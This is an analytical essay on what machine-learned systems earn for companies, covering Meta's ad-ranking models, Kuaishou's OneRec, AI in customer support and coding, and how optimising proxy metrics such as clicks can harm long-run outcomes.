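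When someone opens Instagram, Meta has far more ads available than it could evaluate closely before the page loads, so it selects them in stages. First, a retrieval system called Andromeda uses a fast, fairly crude model to cut the whole pool to a short list. A ranking model then evaluates each ad on the list more carefully, predicting how likely the person is to click on it or buy something. Finally, an auction combines these predictions with advertisers' bids to choose which ads to show.

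Models that handle live advertising requests must respond quickly, which limits their size. Meta therefore built one very large model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), mostly to help train the hundreds of smaller models that do this. GEM learns from billions of daily interactions with advertisements and ordinary posts, including histories of up to thousands of events per person. It can use how a person responds to video advertisements on Instagram to predict what they will do on Facebook. Meta trained GEM on thousands of GPUs, the processors that companies also use to train language models.

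Meta passes GEM's knowledge to smaller models mainly through knowledge distillation. Suppose a person scrolls past two advertisements, one for running shoes and one for a tractor. The record shows no click on either, but GEM might have estimated the probability of a click at 4% for the shoes and 0.01% for the tractor. A small model that trains on these estimates as well as the record learns that the person was much more likely to click on the shoes. GEM's estimates can be out of date by the time the smaller model uses them, so Meta adds a small component that corrects them with the latest real outcomes. The smaller models also use GEM's compact descriptions of people and advertisements, and some reuse parts of GEM directly. Meta says the combined effect is twice that of ordinary distillation.

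In 2026 Meta began to change the retrieval stage too. Its Generative Recommender uses a language model to reason about an advertisement's content and a person's preferences together and predict the best match, so it no longer has to score every candidate separately. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, reports that the system can place new advertisements with little history. Richardson and colleagues worked on the same problem at Microsoft in 2007, using a far smaller model and handmade features.

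### The reported gains, and what 1% is worth

Meta announces results from its advertising models nearly every quarter. The figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from its engineers' description of GEM, and those for the third quarter come from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). PPC Land, a news site about advertising, collected the figures for the next two quarters. The last two rows come from Meta's results call for the second quarter of 2026.

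| Quarter | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Launch of GEM | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook Feed |
| Q3 2025 | Lattice, a shared design that replaces many specialized models, extended to advertisements for apps | nearly 3% more conversions for those advertisements |
| Q3 2025 | New ranking model using more data and computing, in a pilot | over 2% more conversions on Instagram |
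| Q4 2025 | Twice as many GPUs for training GEM, and a new way of reading people's histories | 3.5% more clicks on Facebook |
| Q1 2026 | Adaptive Ranking Model, a very large model used live, extended to purchases on other sites | 1.6% higher conversion rate |
| Q2 2026 | New models of users' interests, combined with GEM | 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| Q2 2026 | Language models used to understand preferences, in early pilots | 1% more conversions within apps, on Instagram |

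The newest large figures are the 8.3% gain in clicks and the 15.7% gain in conversions, which Meta repeated in an announcement on 28 October 2026. If both describe the same advertisements, conversions per click rose by about 7% (1.157 ÷ 1.083 = 1.068). That is good for advertisers, who care about sales, and suggests that the models did more than find people who click a lot.

Meta's advertising revenue was $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (MediaPost, *Meta Q3*, 2026). If revenue rises in proportion to conversions, a 1% increase in conversions across all of Meta's apps would bring in an additional $631 million a quarter, or about $2.5 billion a year.

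The assumption is plausible because an advertiser willing to pay $20 for each new customer should pay 1% more to show an ad that is 1% more likely to produce one. But an advertiser with a fixed monthly budget may get the extra customers without spending more, so Meta gains nothing at first. Another may see better returns and move money from television to Meta, so Meta gains more than 1%. Some of the counted conversions would also have happened without the ad.

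Meta's ad prices suggest that the rule may not hold for the largest gains. If a 15.7% rise in conversions on Facebook had raised revenue by the same proportion, one quarter's improvements should have raised ad prices there by about as much. The average price of an ad across all of Meta's services rose by 12% in a whole year, and the company attributed part of that to the economy and exchange rates. The comparison is loose, because growth in regions with cheaper ads pulls the average down and Facebook is only one of Meta's apps. Still, all the listed gains together are hard to reconcile with a 12% rise unless many of them applied to only part of the business or raised revenue by less than the reported percentage.

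Gains for ordinary posts are much smaller. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta launched what it called its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. Sessions on Instagram rose by 0.15%. The app has 2 billion daily users, and it is harder to increase how often people use it than how often they click on an advertisement.

### Kuaishou's single model

The Chinese video company Kuaishou has gone further than Meta in replacing the stages. In a chain of models, each model is trained for a narrow task, and an early filter may discard a video that the final ranking model would have put first. The company also has to run every model, supply it with data and maintain it.

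Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that handles the whole recommendation process, with no list of candidates to score. The engineers first turn each video into a short series of codes, so that similar videos share codes. The model then takes the codes of the videos a person has watched and generates the codes of the videos to show next, much as a language model continues a text.

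Kuaishou tested the OneRec model on 5% of its traffic. On its own, the model produced almost no gain in time spent in the apps. The engineers then had it generate several options and used a reward model to pick among them. The reward model predicts how much a person will like each option. With this change, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and by 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version.

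OneRec cut operating expense to 10.6% of the old pipeline's, a far larger change than its gain in the metric. Even the first version, which only matched the old system's results, was worth launching under the decision rule for deployment because it cost about a tenth as much to run.

In the test, generating videos similar to those people already watch matched the old chain's performance. The improvement came from the last step, which chose among those videos based on how much people were predicted to like them. Whoever defines the reward decides what the system gets better at, so Kuaishou could use the same system for a different goal by changing the reward.

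### Why these gains create a demand for larger models

Companies in recommendation and advertising often have a reason to keep improving their models after a profitable 1% gain, because the gains seem to grow with the computing power used to train the models. Researchers call a regular relationship of this kind a scaling law. Meta says that GEM's performance improves cost-effectively with more data and computing. In 2026 it also reported "healthy scaling laws" while training a large model on recommendation data, though it described that work as a research milestone.

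A simple version shows what follows. Suppose that every doubling of computing raises advertising revenue by the same fraction, a. If R is yearly revenue and C is yearly spending on computing, then

extra revenue = a × R × log₂(C) + a constant.

Each further dollar buys less than the one before. The company should keep spending until the next dollar of computing brings in just one dollar, which happens at

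C = a × R ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × a × R.

Meta has not published its value of *a*, so this example uses an invented value of 0.5%. Multiplying the latest quarter's advertising revenue by four gives $252 billion a year, for which the best budget is about $1.8 billion. A company with a hundredth of that revenue should spend about $18 million, and would end up with a much smaller model even if its engineers were just as good.

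If a better model design makes each doubling bring 1%, the best budget doubles to $3.6 billion. Meta described a similar improvement in 2025, when changes to GEM's design doubled the benefit from a given amount of data and computing. The company could have taken the same gain for less money, but it wrote that the change would let it keep scaling up training "at an attractive ROI" (return on investment).

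In the formula, the best budget in dollars does not depend on the price of computing, so if the price falls by 90%, the company spends the same amount and buys ten times as much computing. Kuaishou might treat its saving on OneRec the same way. OneRec costs 10.6% of what Kuaishou used to spend, so the company could run a system about nine times as expensive as OneRec without exceeding its old spending.

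The formula assumes that each doubling will keep producing gains. The gains may stop once a model has learned all that people's histories can reveal about their next purchase, and nobody outside the companies can tell how close that point is. Engineers also have to keep the hardware busy. When Meta increased the number of GPUs for GEM by a factor of 16, useful computing rose by a factor of 23 because each chip also did 1.43 times as much useful work. Without that efficiency gain, the larger model would have been less cost-effective.

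GEM is a specialized model, so making it bigger would not by itself give anyone a reason to build better chatbots. But Meta now uses general language models in the same systems. By mid-2026 it was using a language model to label the topic and tone of every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels for its ranking models. It had begun to use Muse, its own family of general models, for some of this work. Meta also uses AI agents to test ranking changes, and said that the number of launches from these agents had grown. A better general model can therefore improve the advertising business's metrics as well as bring in subscriptions.

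Meta's advertising business also makes a large investment in AI less risky. On the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued for building computing capacity early in case superintelligence arrived within a few years. If it took longer, he said, Meta would use the capacity to speed up its core business, which could "profitably use much more compute" than it had. In the worst case, Meta would slow its building for a while. A start-up with no advertising business would instead have to find customers for its models or sell the capacity.

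This fallback weakens as the investment grows. Improving advertisements could justify the budget in the example above several times over, but it would less easily justify everything that Meta now spends.

### Meta's accounts for 2026

Meta (2026) reported that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier, while its costs were 68% higher. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, fell from 40% to 20%.

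Most of that fall came from a legal settlement, not from computing. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, reports a $9.89 billion charge for settling claims that the company's apps had harmed teenagers' mental health. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, puts operating income without the charge at $22.9 billion. The other adjusted figures here are based on that number.

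| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | +26% |
| Costs | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | +68% |
| Costs without the settlement charge | $30.7 billion | $41.7 billion | +36% |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | −37% |
| Operating income without the charge | $20.5 billion | $22.9 billion | +11% |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
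| Operating margin without the charge | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion | |

The settlement explains about 15 of the 20 points. Excluding it, profit grew, but costs still grew faster than revenue. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 82 cents of extra cost, compared with an average of 60 cents per dollar of revenue a year earlier.

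The adjustment could understate or overstate the underlying growth in costs. Meta's costs in the third quarter of 2025 also included legal charges, whose size it did not give on the call, and removing them too would make the underlying growth look larger. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company had set aside an undisclosed sum for a privacy penalty without stating in which quarter. If some of it fell in the third quarter, the underlying growth was smaller.

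Costs also grew faster than revenue in the previous quarter, when legal charges were smaller. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose by 28% and costs by 55%, which reduced its margin from 43% to 31%. Excluding $2.4 billion of legal charges and $1.2 billion of severance pay, operating income rose by 9%. The company listed pay, infrastructure, legal costs and fees for using other developers' AI models among the main causes of the increase in costs.

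Meta's costs will probably keep rising because spending on data centres enters them gradually. When Meta buys servers, it records the full price as capital spending immediately but spreads it over several years of costs as depreciation. The company expects capital spending of $135 to $145 billion in 2026. If it buys $140 billion of equipment that lasts five years, its costs rise by $28 billion a year, excluding electricity. To cover that $28 billion from advertising alone, Meta would need about 11% more advertising revenue than it has now, which by the proportional rule means 11% more conversions on every app. That increase would cover only a single year's purchases. Meta also has $454.52 billion in commitments it cannot cancel, most of them for AI infrastructure.

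Zuckerberg's case that the investments are "paying off" rests on the growth of Meta's advertising revenue, which is rising by more dollars a year than any other company's. Growth alone doesn't prove this, because revenue also rose by 26% in the third quarter of 2025, when costs rose by only 32%. Maintaining the same percentage growth on a larger base means adding more dollars each year, so the growth rate isn't a sign of failure, but it doesn't show a new effect from the extra spending either.

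Meta's accounts don't show whether the ranking models pay for themselves, because Meta does not report what GEM costs, and the same data centres train its chatbot, its image generators and the agents it hopes to sell. My guess is that the ranking models earn back their cost many times over, given the value of 1%, and that the fall in margin mostly reflects spending on products that do not yet earn much. Meta could test the guess about ranking models by keeping a holdout group on last year's models.

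### What companies leave out

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that run them, which choose what to disclose. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt are unusually frank about this in their 2015 Netflix paper. They print a graph of how recommendations spread viewing across the catalogue, but remove the numbers from both axes "for competitive reasons". They also report that Netflix's tests produced several clear wins each year, in which both viewing and retention improved. More often, total viewing rose without a detectable change in retention. More often still, people used the altered part of the page more but watched no more overall, sometimes because they had only moved their viewing from one row to another. A company could truthfully report this last kind of result as "engagement with our new feature" even though it had gained nothing.

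The same paper describes tests in which retention appeared to rise but viewing did not. When Netflix repeated those tests, the rise in retention usually vanished. Outsiders cannot check a figure from an earnings call by repeating a test.

Meta's announcements leave out most of what readers need to judge them. The company gives no sample size, duration or margin of error for the 15.7%, and does not say whether it compares the new models with the ones they replaced or with something older. In 2025 it credited Andromeda with a 14% rise in "ads quality", which it did not define on the call. It also reported that $75 billion a year of revenue came through Advantage+, its automated tools for running campaigns. That figure includes all spending through the tools, even money that advertisers would otherwise have spent on campaigns they ran by hand.

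Lifts from different quarters also can't simply be added together. A change on Facebook may attract purchases that Instagram would otherwise have generated, and two models tested separately may find the same likely buyers. The combined effect of a year's launches is nearly always less than the sum of their separate effects. Companies that keep a holdout group could measure this combined effect, but they seldom publish it.

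Customer stories are even weaker evidence. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Meta said that daily WhatsApp bookings at Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, rose by 44% after it began using an AI agent there. That figure compares bookings with the same month a year earlier, so it includes any growth Movida would have had anyway, and some customers may have switched from booking by telephone. More than a million businesses were using these agents each week, so some would have had an excellent month even if the agents had no effect.

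Companies also disclose little about costs. Kuaishou is unusual in reporting operating expense, which makes its report much more useful than one that gives only a lift, although the figure is a ratio rather than an amount of money. Meta says GEM is four times as efficient as its older models but doesn't say what either costs to run, so nobody outside the company can apply the decision rule to GEM.

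The audience for each document explains some of the pattern. Engineers write papers partly to attract other engineers, and executives speak on earnings calls to people who may buy the shares. Securities law requires companies to publish some unwelcome facts. Rijo notes that Meta's results announcement, slides and call on 21 October 2026 did not mention the $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge had imposed that day, but the quarterly filing disclosed it. No such law covers failed A/B tests, so investors can check Meta's total costs every three months but cannot verify the lifts it reports.

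## Case studies from sales, customer service and other costs

### Seven experiments at a shopping platform

Outside researchers occasionally get access to the kind of data that Meta does not publish. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven randomized experiments that one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Its sellers, most of them small businesses, serve buyers in more than 100 countries and about 20 languages, so the company needs a lot of text written or translated. In each experiment, the company added a language model to one part of this work and kept prices and everything else the same.

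| Use of the language model | What the control group got | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that no service was available | 44,614 customers | 16.3% more sales |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | 2.9% more sales |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions by people, if any | 4.8 million customers | 2.1% more sales |
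| Marketing notifications on phones | Standard messages by staff | 13.7 million customers | 1.6% more sales, not significant |
| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | 4.5% lower sales, not significant |
| Defending sellers in payment disputes | Human agents | about 30,000 customers | 15% higher success rate |
| Translating live support chats | Agents replying in English | about 200,000 customers | 5.2% higher satisfaction |

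The researchers had detailed sales records for the first five experiments. The last two results come from the company's own data scientists, who did not report whether those results were statistically significant. Managers had picked the uses that looked most promising, so an average use of AI at the company would probably have done worse. Two of the five researchers consulted for the company during the project, and a third worked there.

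The chatbot's gain is so large mainly because people in the control group who asked about a product got no answer. The platform reserved its human agents for customers who had already bought something. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with a gain anywhere from about 5% to 28%.

Further tests help to separate the value of the AI from the value of having someone to ask. The chatbot alone did about as well as human agents. When it could pass difficult questions to a person, customers spent 25% more than those with no service and 11.5% more than those who dealt only with human agents. The evidence for the second figure is weaker (p between 0.05 and 0.1). Together, the two figures suggest that human agents alone would have raised sales by about 12% (1.25 / 1.115 ≈ 1.12). The company could have had much of the gain years earlier by hiring people, but presumably it did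 not expect the extra sales to cover their wages.

Search and product descriptions already worked reasonably well. The old search system translated each query into English and passed it to an ordinary learned ranking model, while the new one first inferred the shopper's intent. The company tested this in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the old system had translated poorly, so the gain might be smaller in Spanish or French. For descriptions, the model added to whatever people had already written. In the English-language part of the test, sales of products with fewer than 50 words of description rose by 6.5%, and sales of the others did not change significantly.

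Neither advertising use had a detectable effect on sales. For the notifications, the model wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages, compared with about 2,000 in the control group, but as a precaution the company sent them to only about 40% of the people in the treatment group. Only 0.16% of customers bought anything on the day the researchers analysed. The company would need about 226 million people per version to reliably detect a 1.6% rise in sales, by the usual sample-size formula. The share of people who bought did show a statistically significant rise, of 3.0%, which was easier to detect because a few unusually large orders cannot distort a yes-or-no outcome.

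The model's advertisement titles seem to have failed, because they attracted fewer views and clicks than those written by experienced sellers. Nobody had trained the model for advertising, and it left out keywords that shoppers commonly search for. The chatbot had less to compete with, since the alternative was an apology.

In the payment disputes, a customer asks for a charge to be reversed and the seller has to show that it was justified. Sellers ignored more than half of these disputes, and the three to five outsourced workers who stepped in mostly sent standard replies. An AI agent could prepare a proper defence for each one. In the live chats, customers around the world dealt with agents in the Philippines who wrote in English, because native speakers of each language would have cost about three times as much. Machine translation improved the service without the company having to pay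 those higher wages.

### What the gains are worth in a year

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive effects on sales add between $4.63 and $5.18 per consumer a year. They multiply the gain in each test by the number of times the test period fits into a year. The search test raised spending by 6.48 cents per customer over nine days, and a year contains 40.6 nine-day periods, so search adds an estimated $2.63. The chatbot adds $1.31 to $1.64, product descriptions 54 cents and notifications 15 to 37 cents. Search's percentage gain was less than a fifth of the chatbot's, but it contributes about half the total because people search far more often than they ask for help.

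The calculation assumes that the typical time between uses equals the length of each test, which is doubtful for the chatbot. Everyone in that test had asked a question before buying, and the estimate assumes that an average consumer does so every two months. If an average consumer asks only once a year, the chatbot adds 27 cents. The search figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about 13 cents to $5.13 a year. Finally, the total assumes that the four gains add up, which gains from separate tests seldom do.

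These figures are sales, not profits. If each extra dollar of sales yields 5 cents of profit, $5 per consumer adds 25 cents of profit, or $50 million a year for a platform with 200 million buyers. The researchers do not report what the AI cost to build or run.

The company evidently thought language models were worth paying for. It used them for a handful of tasks in 2023, more than 40 in 2024 and over 60 in 2025. Requests to its AI tools rose from about 50 million a day in mid-2024 to more than a billion a day a year later. Even at a hundredth of a cent each, a billion requests a day would cost $36.5 million a year, so a use that brings only a small gain might well lose money.

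### Why savings are harder to collect than sales

When a chatbot persuades more people to buy, the money arrives without any further decision by the company. A tool that saves staff time brings in nothing until the company pays for fewer hours or finds something valuable to do with them:

yearly saving = paid hours released × hourly wage − cost of extra mistakes − cost of the AI.

Suppose a company employs 100 support agents at $40,000 a year each, and a new tool lets them resolve 14% more issues per hour. About 88 agents could then do the same work, saving $480,000 a year in wages. If the company keeps all 100, queues get shorter but the wage bill stays the same. If it reduces staff only by not replacing agents who leave, and 20% leave each year, getting down to 88 takes about seven months.

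Wages matter because the tool costs about the same wherever the company uses it. With agents who earn $10,000 a year, the same improvement would save only $120,000. Mistakes can also cancel the saving. If the 100 agents handle 800,000 chats a year, and the tool causes one extra error in every 100 chats at a cost of $60 each, the company loses the whole $480,000 saving.

Time savings are hardest to turn into lower costs when they are small and spread over many people. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which workers reported that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their hours, or 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. In a call centre where everyone does the same job, the time saved by 36 workers adds up to one full-time post, but an office with one accountant and one lawyer cannot combine their savings this way.

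### Support agents with an AI assistant

The best-known study of AI and staff time took place in a setting where such pooling is possible. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents provided technical support to businesses in relatively long, complex conversations. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14% on average, and Fang and colleagues cite about 15% from the 2025 version of the study.

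A staged introduction works as a natural experiment because agents still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it. It is weaker evidence than random assignment because, if managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving, the comparison would overstate its effect.

Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the most skilled gained little, most likely because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. Employers could hire less experienced people or spend less on training them. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, customers' sentiment also improved and fewer agents quit. Lower staff turnover reduces recruitment costs, but it also slows any plan to shrink the team by not replacing people who leave.

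*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI assistant helped agents identify problems sooner and finish chats faster, and customers gave higher ratings. But the experiment detected no fall in the number of customers who had to get in touch again, and the assistant seemed to disrupt the best agents' routines, which may slow them down. Shorter chats still save money if customers come back no more often than before, but the savings would be larger if the assistant also helped solve more problems the first time.

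### Klarna's support assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, went further and gave most of its support chats to an AI system. It announced in February 2024 that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was working in 23 markets and more than 35 languages (reproduced in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction matched that with human agents. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve the company's finances by $40 million, Fortune (2024) reported that month.

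Klarna did not describe a control group, and the assistant may have received easier conversations than people did, which would have taken less time whoever answered them. If each of the 2.3 million chats had taken up 11 minutes of an agent's working time, they would have required over 2,600 agents working 160 hours a month. To arrive at 700 agents, Klarna must have assumed that agents handle several chats at once, or that many of the conversations would never have reached an agent.

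Klarna achieved some of its savings from AI by not replacing staff who left. By December 2024 it had stopped hiring and its wage bill was shrinking, according to Fortune (2024). The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised the remaining employees part of the gains through faster pay rises. This probably made them more willing to use AI, but it also reduced the company's share of the savings.

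In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had cut too deeply and was hiring people again for premium support, according to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026). Business Analytics Review, a newsletter, attributes the change to a decline in quality. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that AI still answers the easy questions, while people look after the most valued customers. Klarna has recruited some of these agents from its users and lets them log in when demand is high, so it does not have to pay a large permanent team.

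On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). The number of agents was only 22% higher than in the assistant's first month, about a year and a half earlier. Klarna got most of the labour savings almost immediately, then spent much longer finding out which customers still needed a person.

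Klarna's support cost per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 over two years, according to Business Analytics Review. This figure is more useful than an estimate of how many agents' work the AI does, because it should include spending on both the AI and the people Klarna rehired. But there is no comparison group, so other changes at the company could account for part of the fall, and the figure leaves out any customers who left after bad service.

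Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski now expects Klarna's whole workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs. About 20% of staff leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in two years and to about 1,200 in four, so even this plan leaves room for substantial hiring.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Some costs involve no staff, which makes savings much easier to verify. Data centres, for example, use a great deal of electricity to keep their servers cool. In July 2016, Evans and Gao announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that a learned system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This is an unusually clear business metric because a meter records the electricity and every unit has a price, so Google pays less as soon as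 it uses less. Engineers can also compare periods with and without the system, as long as they allow for the weather and the servers' workload.

The 40% cut applies only to the electricity used for cooling. If cooling takes up a tenth of a data centre's electricity, the cut reduces the total electricity bill by 4%.

A later version controlled the cooling equipment directly. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30% within months and expected more as it widened the limits on what the system could do. The limits protected servers that cost far more than the electricity, but they also kept the system from trying some settings that might have saved energy. It still found methods that surprised the staff, such as using winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

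### Code by the line

Software companies have deployed AI more thoroughly than almost any other companies, but they measure its benefits much less well. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

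These figures show that Anthropic's engineers work in a new way, but they are hard to turn into a value. The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The two numbers also fit together oddly, because if people still wrote 10% of 45 times the old volume, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. Unless the two figures count different things, Claude's share would have to be about 98% or more for engineers to be writing less by hand than they did then.

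The Decoder (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called the real productivity gain unclear. If the two multiples measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. It is hard to believe that the value of the work rose that much. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers a drastic acceleration through AI "imminent". If so, the effect should eventually appear in measures other than the amount of code.

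More code can even be a bad sign. Engineers have to maintain every line, so replacing 1,000 lines with 200 that do the same job usually improves the program. When people wrote code by hand, the effort discouraged them from writing too much of it. An AI agent can produce a long solution as easily as a short one, so the number of lines is now a worse measure of the work behind them.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent is easier to evaluate because the project had a definite end. The company used Copilot to move the program from the programming language TypeScript to another, Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks, during which GitHub kept releasing updates. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines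 credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. That is about 15 cents a line, excluding staff pay.

Engineers submitted the code for human review in 128 batches, averaging about 6,250 lines each. Nobody can check that much code closely, so automated tests had to catch most of the errors. Willison (2026) describes the same approach in the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. That project added about a million lines at an estimated cost of $165,000 and relied on a test suite with a million checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the new version since June 2026 and starts 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change.

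A rewrite can succeed even if customers notice little difference after a million new lines of code, because the aim is a program that does the same things as before but runs faster or is easier to maintain. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". AI changed the decision by cutting the project's cost, while its benefit stayed the same. Suppose such a rewrite is worth $500,000 to a company and would once have cost $3 million. If it now costs $300,000, including staff, the company gains $200,000, not $2.7 million, because it would never have spent the $3 million.

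### Where the large gains come from

The gain from a learned system often depends more on what it replaces than on how good it is. One platform, with the same technical team, gained 16.3% from a chatbot that answered customers who had previously received no reply, but nothing from a model that replaced experienced sellers' advertisement titles. The same pattern appears among users of a single system. Fang and colleagues found that customers who had spent little on the platform in the previous month responded more than regular buyers, who probably already knew how to find things. Inexperienced support agents gained more than experts for much the same reason.

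The gains from a company's first uses of AI may therefore be a poor guide to later gains. Managers naturally start where the existing service is bad or missing. Once a chatbot is in place, its successor has to improve on it, and Booking.com's experience replacing successful models suggests that the next gain will be much smaller. A company is unlikely to gain another 16% from each new model, even if the models keep getting better.

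Companies are more likely to discover a gain from AI when it is easy to measure. The platform needed two months to learn that its chatbot increased sales, and Google could read its saving from a meter. Support centres can count resolved issues, but they also have to check whether customers come back with the same problem. Software teams have no comparable measure, but AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so rapid deployment doesn't always require a measured gain. Engineers who use a tool all day can see that it finishes work they would otherwise have to do, and they may not wait for a controlled experiment.

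Mistakes limit how companies can use AI, and a good average result can hide that limit. The shopping platform followed purchases for a year and found that AI had not led to more returns or worse ratings. Product returns fell by 3.9% with the new descriptions and by 11.4% with the new notifications. The company also risks little when its chatbot gives a wrong answer, because the average order is worth under $30.

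Suppose an AI reply saves $3 compared with a human one. If each extra mistake costs $30, the company saves money as long as the AI makes fewer than one extra mistake in 10 replies. If a mistake costs $3,000, as it might in a dispute over a loan, the limit is one in 1,000. A company can tolerate more mistakes if it makes each one less costly. The platform did this by having its chatbot pass hard questions to a person, and Bun's developers did it by testing the new code before anyone used it. Building those safeguards takes time, and a company without them may have to leave a capable system unused.

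## When a better metric does not mean a better outcome

When the shopping platform added language models, returns and ratings did not get worse, so its extra sales probably came from better service. Other companies have raised a metric while making their product worse, and such a change counts as a success in an A/B test on that metric.

### How a proxy fails

Suppose a news app judges its headlines by clicks, because readers who click more tend to come back more often. Its engineers train a model to choose and word headlines to get the most clicks. The model can do this by finding stories readers will enjoy, or by leaving the key fact out of a headline so that readers have to click to learn it. Both kinds of click look the same in the data. If leaving out facts is the easier way to get clicks, the model will do it more often, and a click will no longer be good evidence that a reader is satisfied.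 This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Say the app has 100,000 readers who click once a week on average, and 90% of each week's readers return the next week. With the new headlines they click 1.2 times a week, but only 87% return. If no new readers join, the clicks develop like this:

| Week | Clicks, old headlines | Clicks, new headlines | Difference |
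|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 120,000 | +20% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 104,400 | +16% |
| 7 | 53,144 | 52,035 | −2% |
| 26 | 7,179 | 3,691 | −49% |
| All weeks together | 1,000,000 | 923,077 | −8% |

A two-week test would report a lift of 18% for a change that eventually costs the app 8% of its clicks. If a reader clicks c times a week and returns with probability r, that reader's expected clicks over all weeks are

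c + cr + cr² + … = c ÷ (1 − r).

The old headlines give 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 clicks per reader and the new ones 1.2 ÷ 0.13 = 9.2.

The fall in return visits in this example is large enough that anyone who checked would notice it. Realistic changes are smaller, and the harm is harder to see. A drop in the return rate from 90% to 89.8% cancels a 2% rise in clicks, since 1.02 ÷ 0.102 is also 10. By the usual sample-size formula, a test needs 360,000 users per version to detect that drop but only 40,000 to detect the rise, assuming that weekly clicks have a standard deviation of 1. A test with 100,000 users per version would reliably find the gain and probably miss the loss.

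### More advertisements in an app store

An Android app store in Asia with about 40 million monthly users measured a trade-off of this kind. It earns most of its money from advertisements above its search results and normally showed one per search. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) analysed a 66-day experiment, begun in September 2023, that randomly assigned more than five million users to see between one and six advertisements per search. The paper reports revenue on an artificial scale because the store keeps the real amounts private.

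| Advertisements per search | Revenue per user | Apps installed per user | Users who search on a given day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.72 | 3.19 | 4.95% | 5.14 |
| 2 | 41.61 | 3.15 | 4.92% | 5.16 |
| 4 | 46.39 | 3.10 | 4.87% | 5.31 |
| 6 | 51.18 | 3.03 | 4.84% | 5.31 |
| Change from 1 to 6 | +43% | −5% | −2.2% | +3.3% |

People searched more as the results got worse, probably because the advertisements pushed the app they wanted down the page and they had to try again. A company that measured engagement by searches per user would have concluded that people liked the extra advertisements. Bing's engineers had seen the same pattern years earlier.

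The store could easily decide that the extra revenue is worth the harm. Revenue per user rose by 43% even with the lower engagement, so use would have to fall by about another 30% to cancel the gain. Engagement was still slowly falling among users who saw four or more advertisements, and 66 days may be too short to see where it settles. But the store has over 70% of its market, so unhappy users have few alternatives.

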